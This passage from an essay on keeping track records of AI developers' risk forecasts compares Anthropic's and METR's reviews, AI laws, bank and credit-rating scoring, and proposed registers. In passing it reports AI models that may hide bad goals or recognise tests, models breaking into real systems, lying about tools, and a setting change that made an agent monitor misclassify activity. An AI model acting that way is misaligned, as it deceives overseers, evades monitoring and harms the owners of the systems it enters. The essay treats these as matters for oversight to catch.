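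| Resolved outcomes | Within weeks, if the developer keeps its graders | Sometimes, if someone demonstrates the ability | Almost never |
| A rival on the same questions | Yes, the previous model's rates | Rarely, since outside reviewers seldom give probabilities | Rarely, for the same reason |

Even the ordinary failures are not fully independent, because one fault in OpenAI's simulated environment can spoil several forecasts at once. Forty forecasts from two releases therefore provide much less evidence than one forecast from each of 40 releases.

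Developers could collect results faster by forecasting every week instead of once per release. For example, OpenAI could state the probability that its model will lie about tools in more than 200 of every 100,000 replies next week, and an outsider could forecast the same thing from last week's rate. After two years they would have 104 results, enough for an interval of about ±0.32 under the simple formula, which could reveal a very bad forecaster but probably not a slightly bad one.

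## Who checks the record and what follows from it

A forecasting record affects a developer only if somebody keeps it and can act on it. Risk managers call this stage monitoring and review, and Ziosi and colleagues left it out of their survey of open problems to keep the survey manageable. Developers, outside reviewers and governments all do some checking, but nobody is required to compare each of a developer's published risk ratings with what happened.

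### What Anthropic looks back on

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each risk report has to cover three things about the past:

- noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards differed from what the previous report described, and what this meant for the overall risk
- decisions to use new models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable
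- changes to the company's safety roadmap, and any goals it missed

Past risk ratings are not on the list, although the first item can lead to the correction of one. In August, Anthropic corrected its February rating for known weapons after finding that its biological filters had not been running everywhere. If the filters had worked as described and the rating had still been too low, the policy would not have required a correction.

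Anthropic gave the look-back section less than a page in February, which was reasonable for a first risk report. It keeps a better record of its roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic archives the old goals and logs each change with a date and a reason:

| Goal | What the log records |
|---|---|
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security projects | Met by April 2026 |
| Finish the first phase of those projects | Moved from 15 May to 30 September, then "broadly achieved", though without matching physical security |
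| Write an internal report on data retention | Met in March, after which the company decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Met in July |
| Build internal red-teaming that beats outside hackers | Met in October, ahead of the 1 January 2027 target |
| Uphold the document that sets out Claude's values | Retired in October, with one part done less extensively than planned |

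The red-teaming goal is the easiest to check because Anthropic had defined success as its automated system finding more substantial weaknesses than the hackers the company pays. Anthropic compared them on 24 combinations of question and filter, and the system won 23 and tied one. Anthropic still judged the results itself, but outsiders can see what it was assessing.

Anthropic could easily keep the same kind of log for its risk ratings, but it would still be assessing its own work. GovAI points out that the roadmap and risk reports both rely largely on self-reporting.

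In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed one set of tests to give the safety margin its policy called for, which was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up. Its methods could not predict that far with confidence. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal at the time but added that "in the future, quantitative predictions may become necessary".

The people who approve the ratings also decide what follows from them. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only if the company's case depends heavily on competitors creating similar risks anyway. About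 once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but Anthropic says the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

### METR's three reviews

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions are so heavy that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and METR thinks it plausible that some already have. Since April the trust has also been able to demand a review. The Next Web and Zvi noted that the trust had not done so for the August report, although METR has since reviewed parts of that report.

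METR had already reviewed three of Anthropic's earlier assessments:

| Review | What METR agreed with | What it criticised |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | The models might hide bad goals without reasoning about them in writing, and might recognise tests |
| March 2026 | The sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, so they may have missed more |
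| May 2026 | The risk from automated research is very low | The evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this |

METR accepted Anthropic's rating every time, but in May it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In March, too, METR relied partly on what had happened since the release. Checking a rating against later events is a kind of scoring, but it covered only a few weeks.

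Reviewers can also check the facts behind a rating. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview before publishing. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

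METR's draft review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. Its final review listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The corrections improved the report but made it a worse guide to how well Anthropic forecasts on its own. In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of the report it first received and the revised version, and it recommends reading the first review. Anyone keeping a track record of developers' predictions should likewise assess the report as first submitted.

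METR cannot make Anthropic follow its recommendations. In October 2025, METR advised the company to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents. Nine months later, Anthropic discovered that its models had been breaking into real systems. METR also recommended "making more proactive predictions about model performance", which would help calibrate expectations and reveal surprises.

### What the laws require

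California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have rules for the largest AI developers:

| Rule | What a developer must provide | Does it require comparing old assessments with outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report with each new model, regular summaries of the risk from internal use, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | No |
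| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A safety framework and a yearly independent audit | No |
| EU Code of Practice | A safety framework, a report on each model, independent evaluations, and reports of serious incidents | Only if the developer has reason to think its original case no longer holds |

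California's law comes closest to judging the content of a risk assessment. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law therefore doesn't punish a reasonable, honest forecast that turns out wrong, which is sensible because even excellent forecasters are sometimes wrong. From 2027, California's emergency services office will also publish an anonymous yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, but nobody will be able to use it to score a particular company.

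*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Illinois requirement for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". An auditor could find that a developer had followed every procedure even if all its forecasts were wrong. But if a developer promised in its framework to score its forecasts, the auditor could probably check whether it did so.

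Developers who sign the EU's code and sort a risk into levels must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or as probabilities. Someone could later score these estimates against what happened, but the code does not require anyone to do so.

Signatories must also state the conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold, and update the report if something seriously undermines that case, such as a major incident. Of the four rules, this one comes closest to requiring developers to revisit an assessment, but it applies only when something seems to have gone wrong. Much of the material goes to the EU's AI Office without the public seeing it. The office can act on it, and fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever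 is higher.

### How regulators score banks

Bank regulators score banks' risk forecasts, and a bad score costs the bank money. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published the scoring system in 1996. Each day, a bank with an approved risk model estimates its "value at risk", a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a bigger loss is called an exception. Regulators count the exceptions over 250 trading days, roughly a year, and an accurate model should produce 2.5 on average.

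The bank has to hold capital equal to a multiple of its value at risk, and the multiple rises with the number of exceptions. The last two columns give the chance of each result for an accurate model and for one that the bank's losses exceed twice as often as they should:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Original multiplier | Accurate model | Model exceeded on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89% | 44% |
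| 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 3% |

Later versions of the rules have lower multipliers but the same cut-offs. Even with 250 results, a model that fails twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of resulting in no penalty.

The system works well even when methods change. A bank can rebuild its risk model in June, but the exceptions from May may still count, because they are counted against the bank rather than the model. The bank's investments also change during the day, so regulators have banks calculate what they would have lost if they had kept the morning's investments. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they separated errors in their simulated environment from changes in what users asked. A bank with five to nine exceptions is penalized unless it persuades its supervisor that it was unlucky.

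AI developers could meet most of these conditions for ordinary failures, which they can count every day, but they lack an outside supervisor who sees the counts and can impose a penalty. The comparison with banks offers little help for rare disasters, because banks also have too few of them to test their predictions. A year of daily results can show whether a bank's risk model is accurate for the worst day in 100, but it reveals almost nothing about the worst day in 30 years.

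### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, using letters such as AAA or BB instead of probabilities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires registered agencies to publish how their ratings performed over one, three and ten years. An agency must report how many of the borrowers it rated at the start of each period kept their grade, moved to another or defaulted. It must also report how many ratings it withdrew, so readers can see whether it has been dropping cases that would hurt its record. AI developers could similarly report how their assessments of retired models turned out.

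When a rating agency changes its method, it has to apply the new method to its existing ratings within a reasonable time. This keeps old and new ratings comparable, much as rerunning old AI models keeps test scores comparable. The SEC is not allowed to tell agencies how to rate, but it can suspend or cancel an agency's registration for one class of securities. When deciding this, it has to consider whether the agency's ratings for that class have been inaccurate over a sustained period.

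Credit rating agencies' letter grades can be scored because the agencies rate thousands of borrowers and defaults are usually public. If borrowers with low grades default more often than those with high grades, the grades contain information. Anthropic's "low" and "very low" risk ratings could in principle be tested this way, but not with a few ratings a year and no catastrophes.

The agencies also show how poorly a record can carry over to something new. They had rated ordinary corporate bonds for decades before they began grading complicated securities built from home loans. In 2011, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. The sellers of those securities paid for the ratings, so the agencies had reason to be generous. But even an honest agency would have had little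 relevant experience, and an AI developer has the same problem whenever a new model can do something its predecessors could not.

### When the forecaster also decides on release

AI developers, like banks and rating agencies, have reasons to skew their forecasts. If a company has to delay a model when its own risk estimate is too high, it has a strong reason to lower the estimate.

A proper scoring rule would not fix this. Suppose a developer may release a model only if it puts the chance of serious harm at 5% or less, and its staff believe the chance is 8%. Announcing 5% raises their expected squared error by

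(0.08 − 0.05)² = 0.0009.

Suppose a delay would cost a developer $10 million, and the fine for a wrong risk prediction is proportional to the squared error. The fine would have to be more than $11 billion times the squared error to make honesty worthwhile. Even an honest developer would then expect to pay about $820 million, and no company would agree to that.

The obvious remedy is to have the forecast made by a separate team that reports to the board or by people outside the company. But a separate team still depends on the company for its pay, and outsiders know less about the model. Anthropic already bars its external reviewers from having a financial stake in it, and avoids organisations whose revenue depends entirely on companies like itself. These rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't give the reviewers more information. A developer could collect forecasts from its own staff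 and from outsiders and publish both. A large gap between them would be a warning before the release, and the outcomes would later show which forecasts were closer.

### Vague and inflated warnings

A forecaster who expects punishment for mistakes can avoid it by being vague. Numbers also attract more precise criticism than words do. In August Anthropic estimated the chance that a well-resourced group makes and uses a biological weapon much worse than COVID-19. It gave a 1% to 10% chance that a given group would try, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon. Zvi thought the first range seemed rather low and called the last "crazy low". The exchange was useful because readers could see exactly where the two disagreed, but a company that dislikes such criticism could go back to describing the risk as "low" without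 giving numbers.

Forecasters can also protect themselves by exaggerating risk. In a 2008 study of Canadian banks, Christophe Pérignon and two colleagues found that losses exceeded the banks' risk estimates on only two of 7,354 trading days, when accurate models should have produced about 74 such days. The banks were overstating their risk even though this obliged them to hold more capital. A developer that faced a penalty whenever incidents exceeded its forecast would probably forecast too many incidents.

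Sealed forecasts would remove some of this pressure. The developer writes its probabilities in a file and publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. When the developer publishes the file on the scoring date, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the contents have not changed. The file has to include a long random string, or outsiders could discover the forecast by trying every probability from 0% to 100% until one matched. Someone also has to make sure that the developer seals only one forecast per question, because it could otherwise seal a hundred and publish only the most accurate.

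A sealed forecast cannot warn anybody. If a company thinks there is a 20% chance that criminals will use its model in a major attack, the government should know before the release. The company could show the forecast to a regulator straight away, but if the regulator can block the release, the company again has a reason to understate the risk. Sealing therefore suits forecasts of things like failure rates better than forecasts of disaster.

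### Liability and embedded assessors

Lawsuits can also discourage developers from finding out whether their forecasts were right. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on it. Charnock and colleagues warn that if outside assessments stay voluntary, developers that agree to them will take on legal and reputational risks that their less careful competitors avoid.

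Governments could protect developers from penalties when they disclose problems promptly. American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A rule for AI would need similar limits, or a company could excuse serious negligence by reporting it quickly. NASA removes names from the reports, which encourages pilots to be frank, but reports without names would be useless for judging a company's track record. An AI version could waive the fine and still publish the company's name.

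Another remedy is to use embedded assessors rather than rely on developers to report on themselves. Embedded assessors are independent evaluators who work inside a developer, usually at its offices, with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the company to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. Someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have had trouble finding this.

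In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, in Anthropic's case on a continuing basis.

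Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board and eventually to the government. They expect developers to worry about trade secrets, so they suggest that assessors use company computers and wait before joining a competitor.

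To reassure developers, they suggest that a contract could allow a company to withdraw before the assessors publish. This would damage a track record, because the public would see mostly the favourable reports. If developers insist on such a clause, the assessors should at least be free to announce that the company withdrew.

Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and people who spend months inside a company may start to share its assumptions. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support embedded assessors, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

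When forecasts are scored, assessors are most useful for checking what happened. They don't need to predict a filter's failure rate better than the developer does if they can count the failures in the logs.

### A register for one release

These remedies can be combined. Imagine a developer that plans to release a coding model on 1 March 2027. A week earlier, it registers the following forecasts, with probabilities invented for illustration:

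| Question | Forecast | Who settles it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common will each of ten ordinary failures be in the first month? | A limit for each that the real rate has a 90% chance of staying under | An auditor who runs the developer's stored graders | April 2027 |
| Were the biological filters running on every route to the model? | 97% yes | Embedded assessors | June 2027 |
| Will an outside laboratory demonstrate a dangerous ability that the developer said the model lacked? | 10% yes | A government testing institute | September 2027 |
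| Will the model break into more than two real systems without permission? | 5% yes | Embedded assessors, who search the logs | March 2028 |
| Will an outside reviewer conclude that the original risk rating was too low? | 20% yes | A reviewer named in advance | March 2028 |

An independent registrar holds the forecasts. It could be a public institute or a non-profit, as long as it has no say over the release and takes no money from the developer. It publishes the questions immediately and keeps the probabilities sealed until each scoring date. It also writes some of the questions, so the developer cannot choose only easy ones. Outside forecasters answer the same questions, and the previous model's failure rates provide a simple baseline for the first row.

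The registrar also keeps a working copy of the graders. OpenAI could not fairly score some of its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its measurements in the meantime. The developer has to keep the model usable until the last scoring date, even if it no longer offers it to customers. In March 2029 the registrar checks every answer again, because some incidents take many months to surface.

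The first row can be scored much as regulators score banks. Five releases a year with ten limits each make 50 limits, and if the limits are accurate, real failure rates should exceed about five of them. The registrar could set the alarm at ten or more misses, which gives a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. If real rates exceed a quarter of the limits on average, the alarm goes off 84% of the time. These figures assume that the 50 results are independent, so the registrar should check whether the misses all come from one release.

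To keep the developer from setting absurdly high limits, as the Canadian banks did, the registrar also gives each limit a score:

0.1 × (limit − real rate) if the rate stays under the limit

0.9 × (real rate − limit) if it goes over

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating a limit that the rate has a 90% chance of staying under. If the actual rate is 40 per 100,000 replies, a limit of 60 scores 2 and a limit of 30 scores 9. A limit of 400 scores 36, so a greatly exaggerated limit scores worse than a slightly optimistic one.

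A bad record would lead to closer supervision instead of a fine. After an alarm, the developer would have to plan its next model's safeguards as if failures were, say, twice as common as it predicts, and an outside team would assess that model before release. If the assessors found that a filter had not been running, the developer would have 30 days to correct any rating that relied on it. These consequences would apply even if the next model had little in common with the last, just as a bank's exceptions still count after it rebuilds its risk model.

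A developer might still refuse to answer some of the questions, or withdraw a forecast after registering it. The registrar would publish these refusals and withdrawals alongside the scores, just as rating agencies must disclose the ratings they withdraw.
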